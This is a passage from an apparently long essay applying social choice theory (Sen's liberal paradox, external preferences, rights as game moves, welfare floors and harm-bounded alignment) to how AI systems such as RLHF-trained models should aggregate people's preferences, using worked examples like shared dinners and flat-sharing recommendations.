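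R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that such cases are fantasies. He argued that no real Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews so intensely that the desire outweighed the victims' suffering, and that ordinary moral intuitions are not made for imaginary worlds. Chang answers that the desire need not be extraordinary if there are enough persecutors and few enough victims. Hare also expected people to give up harmful desires if institutions discouraged them, but persecution would still be unacceptable if those desires could not be changed.

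Sen's objection applies regardless of how many people there are or how strongly they feel. Suppose a poorer person has a utility of 4 and a richer one has 10, and two policies would each change these figures to 8 and 7. One policy taxes the richer person to help the poorer one, while the other lets the poorer person torture the richer one and enjoy it. A rule based only on utilities must rank the two policies equally, and the sum rule ranks both above doing nothing.

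The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern a person's own goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. Chang gives Dworkin's example of a white applicant to a law school that excludes Black people. The applicant may favour the policy because it improves their own chances, which is a personal preference, or out of contempt for Black people, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that utilitarianism is attractive because it gives everyone's wishes equal weight. But if external preferences count, a person's chance of getting what they want depends partly on how much others respect or like them, which Dworkin called a form of double counting.

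H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences is undercounting, because it ignores something people want. Dworkin later offered a stronger argument. A Nazi who wants Jews to have less of what they want rejects the principle that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so a theory based on that principle cannot treat the Nazi's wish as just another preference to satisfy.

Chang doesn't think counting such wishes is strictly contradictory. A utilitarian can believe that a political view is false and still count the satisfaction of those who hold it. But this utilitarian would sacrifice some people's interests to a false theory because it is popular. That is a good reason, though not a proof, for leaving out the Nazi's wish.

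In 1977 Harsanyi proposed excluding antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* goes further and excludes all external preferences from the utilities that society adds up. Some people do have malicious preferences, and Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic games designed to study people's willingness to make others worse off even at a cost to themselves.

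If the assistant excludes external preferences, the prank loses 8 to 0. The nine colleagues could object that they only want a laugh, which benefits them. Chang points out that Dworkin never defined what counts as a good. If the pleasure of seeing someone else humiliated is a good, every external preference becomes a personal one. The distinction therefore needs a narrower definition of goods, and Chang suggests limiting them to a person's own sensory or physical experiences.

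### Bargaining in the shadow of a lottery

Another way to restrain a majority is to make its victory uncertain. One version of CEV would give each person a delegate, and the delegates would negotiate assuming that a lottery will pick one of them to decide if they can't agree. In the 51% case, the majority would quickly back down, because there would be a 49% chance that the lottery picks a delegate of one of their intended victims.

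But *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* shows that this method favours people who want to do harm. Suppose 99 of 100 people want much the same outcome, which is worth 10 to each of them. The last person, Bill, believes everyone else deserves to suffer. The lottery would pick Bill's delegate 1% of the time.

| Value of Bill's choice to each other person | Expected value of the lottery to each of them | Most that each would give up to avoid it |
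|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| −100 | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| −990 | 0 | 10 |

If Bill's choice would take 990 points from each of the others, they would be better off accepting any agreement that leaves them slightly above zero. They might not have to give up that much, since the outcome depends on how the delegates bargain. But the more harm Bill wants to do, the more he can demand. He does not have to bluff, because his delegate represents what he wants.

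Under the random dictatorship described earlier, the system actually draws a person each time, so Bill would gain nothing by threatening anyone. But he would have a 1% chance of carrying out his wish, which is not much better for the others.

The essay considers letting delegates propose only outcomes that make nobody worse off. This could work for a small group with a harmless fallback, such as ten diners who can each go home and cook. But among billions of people, any choice by a powerful AI, including doing nothing, would leave somebody worse off, so no proposal would qualify. Removing the lottery would take away Bill's advantage but make the 51% certain to win again.

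### Where preferences come from

People may want something only because they are mistaken. Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, wrongly believing that it works better than A. Ron's actual preference is for B, but his informed preference, the one he would have if he knew the relevant facts and made full use of them, is for A. Harsanyi argues that ethics should count informed preferences. If six people in a group prefer X only because they heard a false rumour that Y is dangerous, following the majority does not even give those six what they really want.

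Harsanyi also describes how attitudes spread to people who did nothing to cause them. Someone who once had a bad teacher may dislike a stranger years later for having the teacher's accent. Prejudice against a whole group can grow this way.

Training on such preferences can turn a prejudice that most users don't share into a recommendation for everyone. Suppose a flat-sharing service trains a model on comparisons between applicants who differ only in their names. Forty percent of users always reject the applicant with a foreign name, and the rest have no preference and pick at random. The applicant with the foreign name wins 30% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85. If the starting model picks both applicants equally often and the penalty for moving away from it is small (λ = 0.1), the trained model picks the applicant with the foreign name in about one of every 4,800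 comparisons.

The training method does not treat this as an error. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable, and warns that combined preferences may not reflect people's welfare. American constitutional law is stricter. Chang cites a 1984 case in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not take custody from a divorced mother for marrying a man of another race. Private biases may be beyond the law's reach, the court said, but "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect".

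Deprivation can also lead people to stop wanting more, which philosophers call an adaptive preference. Suppose one good flat and one poor flat are available. A person who grew up in cramped housing rates them 10 and 9, while a person used to comfort rates them 10 and 2. Giving the good flat to the second person produces a total of 19, compared with 12 the other way round, so the sum rule gives the poor flat to the person who has learned to put up with poor housing. List mentions a similar worry about treating a modest person who eats cheap food as being as well off as someone who is satisfied only with caviar.

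Better information may not change an adaptive preference, because a person can know all the facts about good housing and still not mind a poor flat. Harsanyi suggests using other people's experience as evidence. If most people who know a benefit from experience value it highly, someone who shows no interest in it would probably value it too if they were better informed. A housing assistant could reasonably start from this evidence and show the good flat to everybody, but the evidence is a weaker reason for overruling someone who has lived in both kinds of flat and prefers the cheaper one.

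### Deciding which preferences to leave out

The philosopher Robert Goodin uses the term "input filter" for excluding some preferences before adding up the rest. Someone has to design the filter, and the designer can be wrong. Harsanyi concedes that a judge can work out another person's informed preferences only from the best information the judge has. Two judges with different information may therefore attribute different preferences to the same person. In *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, Heath (1988) objects that filtering out rash or excited choices makes Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom.

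Harsanyi's theory partly protects against this by allowing the judge to correct factual mistakes but not to substitute different values. If a gifted young man chooses history over mathematics, an observer can say that he has misjudged his abilities or his job prospects, but not that mathematics is the nobler subject. Harsanyi also distinguishes between preventing people from harming themselves, which is rarely justified, and refusing to help them do so, as when someone declines to buy an alcoholic another drink. By that standard, an assistant has more freedom to withhold a recommendation than to stop someone from choosing the thing anyway. When a preference rests on a false belief, the assistant can often correct the belief and ask again instead of guessing what the person would want.

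Malice is harder to handle this way, since the nine colleagues may know how the victim will feel. Excluding all external preferences would remove malice, but it would also remove kindness. Suppose the ten colleagues are choosing between a pub and a café. Judging only by their own enjoyment, nine would rate the pub 1 point above the café, while the tenth, who is recovering from alcoholism, would rate it 8 points below. The nine care about their colleague, so on balance all ten prefer the café. An assistant that counted only personal preferences would book the pub, by 9 points to 8.

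Chang's own proposal prevents this result by giving unanimous preferences priority over other principles of fairness, which apply only when people disagree. The assistant would then book the café. But if even one of the nine didn't care about the tenth, there would be no unanimity and the assistant could book the pub instead.

Keeping benevolent preferences and excluding malicious ones would deal with both the prank and the pub, but it would also give popular people an advantage. If two colleagues want the last place on a trip equally strongly, counting their friends' wishes gives it to the one with more friends. This is one reason to exclude even kind preferences, as Dworkin did. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng likewise argues that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for others' welfare, whether altruistic or malicious, where it makes their preferences diverge from their own welfare.

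Preferences based on moral convictions raise a similar problem. Dworkin's argument against counting the Nazi's wish also applies to wishes based on any political theory that competes with utilitarianism, including egalitarian theories. Chang cites a narrower proposal by the legal scholar C. Edwin Baker, which excludes only preferences that deny people's equal worth. That would exclude the Nazi's wish, but perhaps not the preferences of someone who believes that certain jobs are immoral for women, just as others are immoral for men.

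One compromise is to give external preferences less weight. At half weight the prank loses by 8 to 4.5, but it wins again if seventeen colleagues would enjoy it. Regan (1978), in *Glosses on Dworkin*, leaves preferences in the count and treats a right as extra weight for some of them. With any fixed weight, a large enough group can still win.

### Checks on political majorities

One argument for majority rule is that democracies have long used it without routinely persecuting 49% of their citizens. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* attributes this restraint to conditions that an AI might remove. Elected officials work within a constitution, and no government can suddenly oppress half the population without losses or risk. A majority that barely cares about a policy will not vote for it if it could lead to civil war. An AI powerful enough to carry out the policy safely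 would take away that reason for restraint.

An assistant that recommends restaurants has no such power, and the colleague who expects a prank can stay away from the party. But everyday systems lack some of the checks of politics. The applicant with a foreign name may never learn that a model passed them over, and the users who rejected similar applicants may not know that their clicks counted as votes. Some of the nine colleagues might be ashamed to support the prank in an open vote, but an assistant that infers their preferences from private ratings would not take that shame into account.

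## Rights over one's own affairs as a limit on aggregation

If a victim's preferences only get extra weight, a large enough group can still outvote the victim. A stronger protection excludes some matters from the group's decision. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from the complaint that majority decision is illiberal. In one of Sen's examples, someone who prefers pink walls to white ones should have them, other things being equal, even if most people would rather the walls were white. Another example is the choice to sleep on one's back or belly. Such choices make up a personal sphere, which each person may settle alone, whatever others prefer.

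### Three ways to protect the allergic diner

The group does not decide matters that fall within a person's own sphere. What the allergic diner eats plausibly falls within that diner's sphere, but what the table orders does not, because ten people are sharing the dish. The diner therefore has a right to refuse the nut dish (B), but not to stop the other nine from ordering it, as the sum rule recommends. If they do, the diner goes hungry even though they have respected that right.

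A side constraint limits what anyone may do to a person. The term comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Teaching notes from Pomona College explain the idea with a sheriff who could save several innocent lives by killing one innocent person. If respect for rights were a goal, the sheriff should do whatever leads to the fewest innocent deaths. As a side constraint, the right not to be killed limits the sheriff's own actions, so the sheriff must spare the one person even if more people die.

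Nozick thought these constraints protect people's capacity to shape their lives according to their own plans (Essential Scholars, 2022). Mougan and Brand (2023), in *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment*, take a related argument from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. If Adam would enjoy something more than Eve does, taking it from Eve and giving it to Adam increases total enjoyment. But the transfer is good for Adam and bad for Eve, and no third person enjoys the total.

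A side constraint against feeding people something that will injure them would stop the assistant from recommending B to a diner who doesn't know about the nuts. Both majority rule and the sum rule would then pick the meat dish (A), which the diner rates 5, over the plain dish (C). But if the diner knows about the nuts and can refuse them, ordering B injures nobody, so the constraint allows it. To be sure of a meal, the diner would need a positive right, which is the term Pattanaik and Xu (2006) use in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* for a right that obliges others to provide something.

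The third option is to give the diner's ratings a heavy weight. If the assistant multiplies them by ten, the totals become 116 for A, 114 for C and 75 for B, so the group avoids the nuts. But in a party of 36 meat-eaters, 18 vegetarians and one allergic diner, B wins again, by 450 to 446 for A. A weight does have one advantage over the sheriff's constraint, which holds however many lives are at stake: it can be outweighed when the stakes for others are enormous.

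### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen showed that even very modest personal spheres can conflict with unanimous preferences. His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two people, whom he calls Prude and Lewd. There are three possible outcomes:

- **a:** Prude reads the book.
- **b:** Lewd reads the book.
- **c:** Nobody reads it.

Prude would most like nobody to read the book (c), but would rather read it (a) than let Lewd enjoy it (b), and so ranks the outcomes c, a, b. Lewd would enjoy reading it (b), but would enjoy making Prude read it (a) even more, and so ranks them a, b, c.

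Outcomes a and c differ only in whether Prude reads the book, so Prude has a right to decide between them. Lewd has the same right over b and c. In Pattanaik and Xu's statement of the condition, if a person has a right over two outcomes and prefers one, society must not choose the other while the preferred one is available. The contradiction then takes three steps:

1. Prude prefers c to a, so society must not choose a.
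2. Lewd prefers b to c, so society must not choose c.
3. Both prefer a to b. If society respects unanimous preferences, it must not choose b.

Nothing is left to choose. Econlib writes the result as a cycle: society prefers c to a, a to b, and b to c.

The conflict can also arise with four outcomes. Suppose Ann has a right over w and x, and Bob has a right over y and z. From best to worst, Ann ranks the outcomes z, w, x, y, and Bob ranks them x, y, z, w. Ann's right puts w above x, and Bob's puts y above z. Both prefer x to y and z to w, so the cycle runs w, x, y, z and back to w. If Ann and Bob had rights over the same pair, disagreeing about it would be enough to create a conflict. So, as Sen proved, no rule can work for all possible preferences, respect every unanimous preference and give at least two people a right over one pair each.

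Unlike Arrow's theorem, this one doesn't require society's preferences to form a consistent ranking or to satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. Making utilities comparable between people doesn't resolve the conflict. Suppose Prude loses 3 points if Prude reads the book and 6 if Lewd does, while Lewd gains 6 points if Prude reads it and 3 if Lewd does. The totals are 3 if Prude reads it (a), −3 if Lewd reads it (b) and 0 if neither does (c), so maximizing the sum requires Prude to read the book.

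### What the theorem does and does not show

*Rights and Social Choice* (2008) states that every such rule violates either somebody's rights or a unanimous preference in some possible situations. These situations need not be common. If Prude and Lewd each cared only about their own reading, Lewd would read the book and neither would object.

The theorem is also compatible with people having rights. Society can respect both rights by letting Lewd read the book, although both people would have preferred a. The theorem doesn't settle whether rights or unanimity should give way. The proof doesn't rely on majority voting, so replacing it with another rule would not remove the conflict.

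Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that rights and unanimity can conflict even when people conceive of the same events differently, as when Prude sees an obscene book where Lewd sees a great novel. So the conflict does not seem to depend on the theorem's assumption that everyone describes the outcomes in the same way.

### Bargaining rights away

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that a person's rights are "his to use or bargain away as he sees fit" (quoted in McQuillin and Sugden, 2009, *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*). Prude has a good reason to bargain, because if Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. If Prude gives up the right to choose c over a, the only remaining requirements are b over c and a over b, so society can choose a.

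The bargain works only if Prude cannot take the book and then leave it unread. Lewd would see that coming and refuse the deal. McQuillin and Sugden examine this problem with an example loosely based on Friedrich Hayek's discussion of a mining town. An employer wants a worker to attend a particular church, and the two rank the four possible outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Worker's ranking | Employer's ranking |
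|---|---|---|
| Job, no church | 1 | 4 |
| Job and church | 2 | 1 |
| No job, no church | 3 | 3 |
| No job, church | 4 | 2 |

If the worker can sign away the right to stay at home on Sundays, the worker and the employer agree on a job with church attendance. Suppose instead that the worker cannot give up this right, and that the employer cannot end the contract without the worker's consent. Once hired, the worker would stop going to church, which is the employer's worst outcome. The employer therefore doesn't hire the worker, and both end up with their third choice, although both would prefer the job with church attendance.

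Gibbard's reply removes the paradox only for rights that people can give up, and there are reasons not to let them give up every right. Hayek worried that the manager of a mining town could use jobs to exercise "an arbitrary and capricious tyranny" over a worker. A worker who promises to go to church in exchange for a job prefers this to unemployment, but if the law makes freedom of worship inalienable, workers who would have got the job anyway don't have to make the same promise.

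An AI system that relied on Gibbard's reply would also need evidence that people had waived their rights. Prude's ranking shows that a waiver would be in Prude's interest, but Prude has not agreed to one. A system that treated the ranking as consent would make Prude read the book without asking first.

### Restricting or discounting meddlesome preferences

Both people in Sen's example have strong preferences about what the other reads. If the sum rule counts these external preferences at weight w, the total for a is 6w − 3 and the total for b is 3 − 6w. If w is below one half, b wins and Lewd reads the book. But, as with the prank, enough objectors can reverse the result for any w above zero.

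Excluding external preferences altogether avoids this problem, but it would also stop the nine colleagues from choosing the café for the sake of the one recovering from alcoholism. A narrower rule would exclude people's preferences only when they are about someone else's private affairs. Prude's wishes about what Lewd reads would then not count, but the colleagues' concern for one another would, because where a group meets isn't any one person's private affair.

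Another option is to hope that people will not have meddlesome preferences. Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend less on rules for social choice than on people's respect for each other's personal choices. That may be true of a society, but it gives a system's designer no protection to build in. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that republicans cannot easily rely on this option. They hold that people are free only if others lack the power to interfere with them at will, so having tolerant neighbours is not enough, because those neighbours could change their minds.

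### Rights as permitted moves in a game

Sen's condition defines a right by what its holder prefers. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) argue that this often conflicts with what people ordinarily mean by a right. In their example, which Pattanaik and Xu retell, two people each own a white shirt and a blue one. They choose shirts at the same time, and neither knows the other's preferences. The first wants their shirts to match, and the second wants them to differ.

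| Outcome | First person's ranking | Second person's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Both wear white | 1 | 3 |
| Both wear blue | 2 | 4 |
| First wears white, second blue | 3 | 1 |
| First wears blue, second white | 4 | 2 |

Suppose both people are cautious and pick the shirt whose worst possible result is less bad. Each then picks white. The second person would have preferred to wear blue while the other wore white. That outcome differs from the actual one only in the second person's shirt, so under Sen's condition the result violates the second person's right. But nobody interfered with either choice, so it is hard to see how anyone's right was violated.

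Nozick, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors and the economist Robert Sugden developed a different account, in which rights are permitted moves in a game. Each person may wear either shirt, and nobody may stop them. In a passage that the economist Claudio Mezzetti quotes, Nozick writes that rights do not rank outcomes. People exercise their rights first, which fixes some features of the world, and a collective procedure then chooses among the remaining possibilities.

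If the same two people were bold and each picked the shirt that could lead to the best result for them, the first would wear white and the second blue. Their preferences haven't changed, but the outcome has, and on this account both outcomes respect their rights. An aggregation rule cannot reproduce this, because it always gives the same answer for the same preference profile. To respect the right, an assistant must let people choose their own shirts. It isn't enough to work out from their preferences what they should wear, even if the calculation always favours the owner of the shirt.

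Pattanaik and Xu also find that the account can't express freedom of religion, because its list of permitted moves leaves out motives. An employer may not fire someone for being a Muslim but may fire the same person for other reasons. A flat-sharing service faces the same difficulty, since it may pass over an applicant for many reasons but not because of their religion.

The account describes rights better than Sen's condition does, but the conflict with unanimity also remains. If Prude is free to leave the book alone and Lewd is free to read it, Lewd reads it, though both would have preferred outcome a. McQuillin and Sugden point out that many supporters of this account accept that the conflict is unavoidable.

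### Giving up the unanimity condition

Sen concluded that people with liberal values may have to give up the unanimity condition. Even a unanimous preference can be open to challenge. Prude prefers a to b because he wants to stop Lewd from enjoying the book, while Lewd prefers a to b because he wants to annoy Prude. Their reasons are opposed, and each concerns what the other should read. In a later article, *Rights*, Sen (1996) notes that the paradox can affect how we interpret both "preference" and "unanimity".

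Critics correctly object that a society without the unanimity condition will sometimes choose an outcome that everybody likes less, such as b. But people can like an outcome less without being worse off under it. Under a, Prude has to read a book that Prude finds disgusting, and Lewd, who would enjoy it, loses the chance to read it. If well-being depends on how people's own lives go, both are better off under b.

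Chang's proposal to give unanimous preferences priority over other principles of fairness would choose option a. The same proposal protected the colleague recovering from alcoholism in the case of the pub and the café. A rule could keep that protection and set a unanimous preference aside only where following it would override what someone wants to do within their own sphere. This compromise is reasonable, but someone would have to decide where each person's sphere ends.

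### Respecting everyone's choices under uncertainty

A similar conflict can arise between people who do not care about each other's affairs. Suppose Ann and Bob have booked separate outdoor tables. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 30%, and Bob thinks it is 40%. Each can buy a cover for their own table. A cover is worth 100 points if it rains and nothing otherwise. Ann would refuse a cover that costs 31 points, and Bob would buy one that costs 39.

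Suppose an assistant has to rank these options using its own estimate of the chance of rain. It agrees with Ann only if its estimate is at most 31%, and with Bob only if its estimate is at least 39%. It can avoid contradicting either of them only by giving one of them no weight, which makes it indifferent to what happens at that person's table.

Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, examines whether less rigid beliefs would solve the problem. In this model, each person, and the planner who combines their preferences, can take many probability estimates seriously, consider some more plausible than others, and leave some options unranked. The model also assumes that each person has at least one pair of outcomes that matters only to them. Nakamura proves that a planner who respects every unanimous preference must give some people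 zero weight unless there is at least one estimate that everybody considers most plausible. Similar beliefs are not enough. If Ann finds 30% most plausible and Bob 31%, the impossibility remains, even if each considers the other's figure almost as good.

The same result follows from two weaker conditions. One requires the planner to respect unanimity only when outcomes are certain. The other requires the planner to follow each person's preference between options that matter only to that person, such as the colour of their shirt. Nakamura calls this second condition Liberalism, after Sen's work.

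The theorem applies to a planner who judges everyone's options by a single set of beliefs, even if the planner leaves some options unranked. An assistant that lets Ann and Bob decide about their own covers doesn't have to judge those options. This is another reason to treat rights as permitted moves. If Ann and Bob shared a table, the assistant would have to form a belief about the weather.

### Mishra's argument about AI alignment

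Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's and Sen's theorems to RLHF, treating the labellers as voters and a model's possible outputs as the options. Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets labellers train a model while treating everyone equally. Mishra also concludes from Sen's theorem that democratic RLHF cannot respect the private ethical preferences of more than one labeller, and that any model trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect.

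Mishra concludes that developers should disclose their voting rules, for example in the documentation they publish with a model. Mishra also recommends building models for particular tasks or groups of users instead of trying to align one model with everyone.

The case for disclosure is good, but it doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem. Many rules treat all voters equally, including the Borda count, which fails a different one of Arrow's conditions. Disclosure matters because reasonable rules can give different results, as three of them do at the shared table. Disclosure would also have to cover more than a rule's name, because standard training follows Borda scores without anyone having chosen them, and the result also depends on who labelled the data, which responses they compared and how strongly the developers penalised changes to the starting model.

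Mishra's illustration of Sen's theorem doesn't work as printed, because it produces no cycle. Two labellers consider three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). Labeller A ranks them 3, 1, 2, and labeller B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra lets B's preference decide between 1 and 3 and between 2 and 3. The order 2, 3, 1 then satisfies both B's rights and the labellers' only shared preference, 3 over 1.

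Giving A the right to decide between 1 and 2 repairs the example. A puts 1 above 2, B puts 2 above 3, and both put 3 above 1, which completes a cycle. But what a widely used chatbot says about a political party affects everyone who asks, so it is not either labeller's private affair. Sen's theorem would be more relevant if each labeller were choosing what the model says to them alone.

The claim that a model must be misaligned with every user goes too far. Sen's theorem shows that a conflict arises for some possible preferences, not for all preferences or all users. Mishra gives the example of a student who doesn't want a classroom chatbot to use language the student considers racist. A chatbot that knows who is asking can follow this wish without changing its replies to anyone else. The theorem would still apply if other people cared about the replies the student gets, but a developer could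 decide to ignore unanimous preferences about those replies.

The theorems also do not support building models for narrower groups. Sen's paradox can arise with only two people, and Arrow's theorem applies to groups of two. A narrower group may be easier to serve because its members want similar things, but that is an empirical question. People who agree about racist language may still disagree about religion or politics.

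Reddy's student essay *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values* compares Mishra's argument with a proposal by Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit. Korinek and Balwit accept Arrow's theorem but argue that AI systems can still follow the values that society broadly agrees on, and fall back on fundamental rights where it disagrees. Reddy replies that Sen's theorem also creates difficulties for this fallback. A more practical difficulty is that people often need rights most when nearly everyone else is against them. If rights apply only where there is no broad agreement, they will not protect the person with pink walls from a neighbourhood that overwhelmingly prefers white.

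### Influence over an AI's preferences about oneself

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* proposes another kind of protection for people affected by very powerful AI systems, which is to give each person meaningful influence over the preferences the AI adopts about them. The essay argues that restricting the AI's actions would not be enough, because a clever AI that wanted to hurt someone would find ways around the restrictions. It would therefore be safer to influence what the AI wants for a person before the AI starts looking for ways to achieve it.

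According to the essay, an AI that does what a group wants cannot also give each person a meaningful influence over what it wants for them. Suppose Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it, but billions of other people would prefer him not to like it. Everyone agrees on everything else, feels equally strongly about the matter, and has no view about personal autonomy. The AI can change Dave without side effects. If it does what the group wants, it changes him, but if Dave has a meaningful influence over what it wants for him, it leaves him alone.

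The argument is valid given these assumptions, but it depends on what counts as doing what a group wants. An AI that follows the group on everything except matters in a personal sphere would not be a group AI in the essay's sense, since it disregards the group's wish about Dave. The argument therefore does not rule out combining collective decisions with personal protection. It does show that the protection has to be a separate rule, because a method that only aggregates preferences will include it only if enough people want it.

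The essay also explains why people may expect a group to protect its members. It compares a group's members to a person's cells. Someone might want to upload their mind to a computer and let every cell of their body die, and nobody would take this as proof that the system had misunderstood their wishes. Similarly, a system can do exactly what a group wants and still harm its members. There is no separate "group" that would object, because what the group wants depends on how the designers chose to settle disagreements.

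### When personal spheres overlap

Dave's case is unusually simple because his habit affects nobody else. Suppose instead that Dave shares an office with a colleague who can't concentrate when Dave cracks his knuckles. The colleague's preference for a quiet office is about the colleague's own life, but satisfying it would restrict what Dave does. If each of them has a decisive say over everything that affects them, the AI can neither stop Dave nor let him continue. If each has only some influence, the AI needs a rule for combining their wishes, and the majority may win again if more colleagues move in.

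Personal spheres cannot include everything that affects a person because, as the essay points out, anything a powerful AI does will leave somebody worse off. The essay's proposal partly avoids this difficulty because it concerns what the AI wants for each person, not every effect of its actions. For the same reason, it protects people less. An AI that wishes Dave well could still flood his house while building a dam for everyone else. The essay accepts that this kind of influence is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

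Sen's example also has overlapping spheres. Because there is only one copy of the book, Pattanaik and Xu describe the case as a problem of allocating a scarce good rather than of letting people run their own lives. Each right also greatly affects the other person. Prude's right replaces Lewd's favourite outcome (a) with Lewd's least favourite (c), and Lewd's right replaces Prude's favourite (c) with Prude's least favourite (b). With two copies, each could decide whether to read one, and the only effect on the other would be annoyance.

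Dave's colleague hears the noise and loses working time, whereas the billions of others only dislike the thought of his habit. This difference suggests a boundary for the personal sphere, which can exclude complaints based only on dislike while still counting complaints like the colleague's. The line isn't always clear, since annoyance at what a neighbour reads can also keep someone awake at night. But a rule that counted every such reaction would leave almost nothing in anyone's personal sphere.

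*The Construction of Rights* (2003) observes that when rights overlap, one person's right to free speech may have to give way to another's right to privacy, but both people still have rights. It cites John Rawls's view that a system can be just if it protects the central range of each basic liberty, even though the liberties limit one another at the edges. For Dave, this would mean that an AI could not alter his personality, however many people wanted it to, because that lies near the centre of anyone's sphere. Cracking his knuckles in a shared office lies near the edge, so the assistant that plans the seating still has to weigh his wishes against his colleague's.

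## Welfare floors and vetoes

A welfare floor protects people in decisions that lie outside anyone's personal sphere, such as what a group orders for a shared table. Masthoff's "average without misery" is a simple version. It discards every option that would leave someone below a set level and applies the sum rule to the rest. If the ratings at the shared table measure welfare, what the group eats depends on how high the floor is set.

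| Floor | Dishes that pass | Choice | Total | Cost of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C | B (nut) | 75 | 0 |
| Above 0, up to 2 | A, C | A (meat) | 71 | 4 |
| Above 2, up to 6 | C | C (plain) | 60 | 15 |
| Above 6 | None | None | – | – |

A floor of 1 keeps the group from ordering nuts and lowers the total by only 4 points. The vegetarians bear the loss, since each of them drops from 9 to 2 while everyone else gains. A floor of 3 protects the vegetarians too, but it lowers the total by 15 points, and the six meat-eaters get a dish they rate 6 instead of 8. A low floor prevents the worst outcomes with little loss to the total, but raising it makes many people give up a lot to spare a few a mediocre dinner.

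Unlike a fixed extra weight, a floor works in a group of any size. Even in the party of 55 described earlier, any floor above 0 rules out the nut dish.

A floor is easy to exploit because a single low rating can rule out an option. With a floor of 1, a vegetarian who really rates the meat dish 2 and the plain dish 6 can get the plain dish by rating the meat dish 0. Under the sum rule, the same lie would lower the meat dish's total by only 2 points. If a meat-eater retaliates by rating the plain dish 0, no dish passes. An assistant can ask for a reason that is hard to fake, such as a medical one, but then people who can't prove a real harm lose their protection.

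If no dish meets the floor, the designer needs a fallback. One option is to lower the floor until one does, which turns the procedure into the least-misery rule.

Someone also has to set the floor, and it can restrain a majority only if the majority cannot adjust it case by case. If the ten diners voted on the floor after reading the menu, they would in effect be voting on the dish. Seven would prefer a floor of 1 to no floor, and six would prefer a floor of 1 to a floor of 3, so the group would eat meat, as it does under majority rule.

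### Harm-bounded alignment

A language model answers countless different questions, so nobody can list its options like dishes on a menu. Wojtowicz and colleagues solve this problem by summarising a model's behaviour in a short list of numbers, the impact vector. As in their result about random labellers, they assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features and that the model chooses between two responses at a time. The impact vector is

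ψ = average over all questions of (p − ½) × α,

where α lists how the two responses differ in each feature and p is the probability that the model picks the first. A model that tosses a coin every time has an impact of zero. To find a person's welfare compared with that coin-tossing model, multiply each entry of ψ by the weight the person gives to that feature, and add up the results.

Suppose a chatbot gets two kinds of question equally often. The two possible replies differ by one unit of detail for the first kind and one unit of humour for the second. The chatbot's impact vector has an entry for detail and an entry for humour, each between −0.25 and 0.25. Nine users give both features a weight of 1. The tenth gives detail a weight of 2 and humour a weight of −4. Always picking the more detailed or funnier reply maximises the total across users. Each of the nine then gets 0.25 + 0.25 =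 0.5, but the tenth gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and would be better off if the chatbot chose by coin toss, which would give 0.

Harm-bounded alignment finds the model with the highest total welfare among those that keep everyone at or above a floor:

1. Welfare is a weighted sum of the entries of ψ, so each floor is a linear constraint. For the tenth user, a floor of 0 means 2 × (detail) − 4 × (humour) ≥ 0.
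2. The impact vectors that models can achieve or approach form a convex set, which means that any mixture of two of them also belongs to it. In this example the set is a square.
3. Finding the best point in such a set under linear constraints is a linear programme, which computers solve routinely.
4. Every point inside the set matches exactly one setting of the parameters that affect the model's choices, so developers can convert the solution back into a model. They can get as close as they like to points on the edge.

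With a floor of 0, the chatbot still always picks the more detailed reply, but it picks the funnier one only 75% of the time. The tenth user now gets 0, and each of the others gets 0.375.

This solution also maximises a weighted total without any floor. If the tenth user counted 2.25 times, the combined weight on humour would be 9 − 2.25 × 4 = 0. Every policy would then give the same weighted total, including choosing the funnier reply 75% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every harm-bounded solution has this form. People who would otherwise fall below their floor may get extra weight, and everyone else keeps their original weight. The extra weight is also the rate at which raising the floor lowers the original total. Here it is 1.25, so raising the floor by 0.1 lowers that total by 0.125.

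This weight also grows with the majority. With 99 other users instead of nine, it would have to rise to 24.75.

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest four floors, which have different effects in the example:

| Floor for each person | Funnier reply chosen | Tenth user's welfare | Each other user's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | −0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| As well off as under a random dictatorship | 90% | −0.3 | 0.45 | 3.75 |
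| A loss of at most 5% of the person's best achievable welfare | 79% | −0.08 | 0.39 | 3.47 |
| As well off as with coin tosses | 75% | 0 | 0.375 | 3.375 |
| The highest level that everyone can reach | 60% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

Some model can always meet or come close to each of these floors, whereas a floor set without checking what is achievable may rule out every model. A "harm-bounded" model can still do harm, because two of the floors in the table leave the tenth user worse off than coin tosses would.

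### What floors cost in real data

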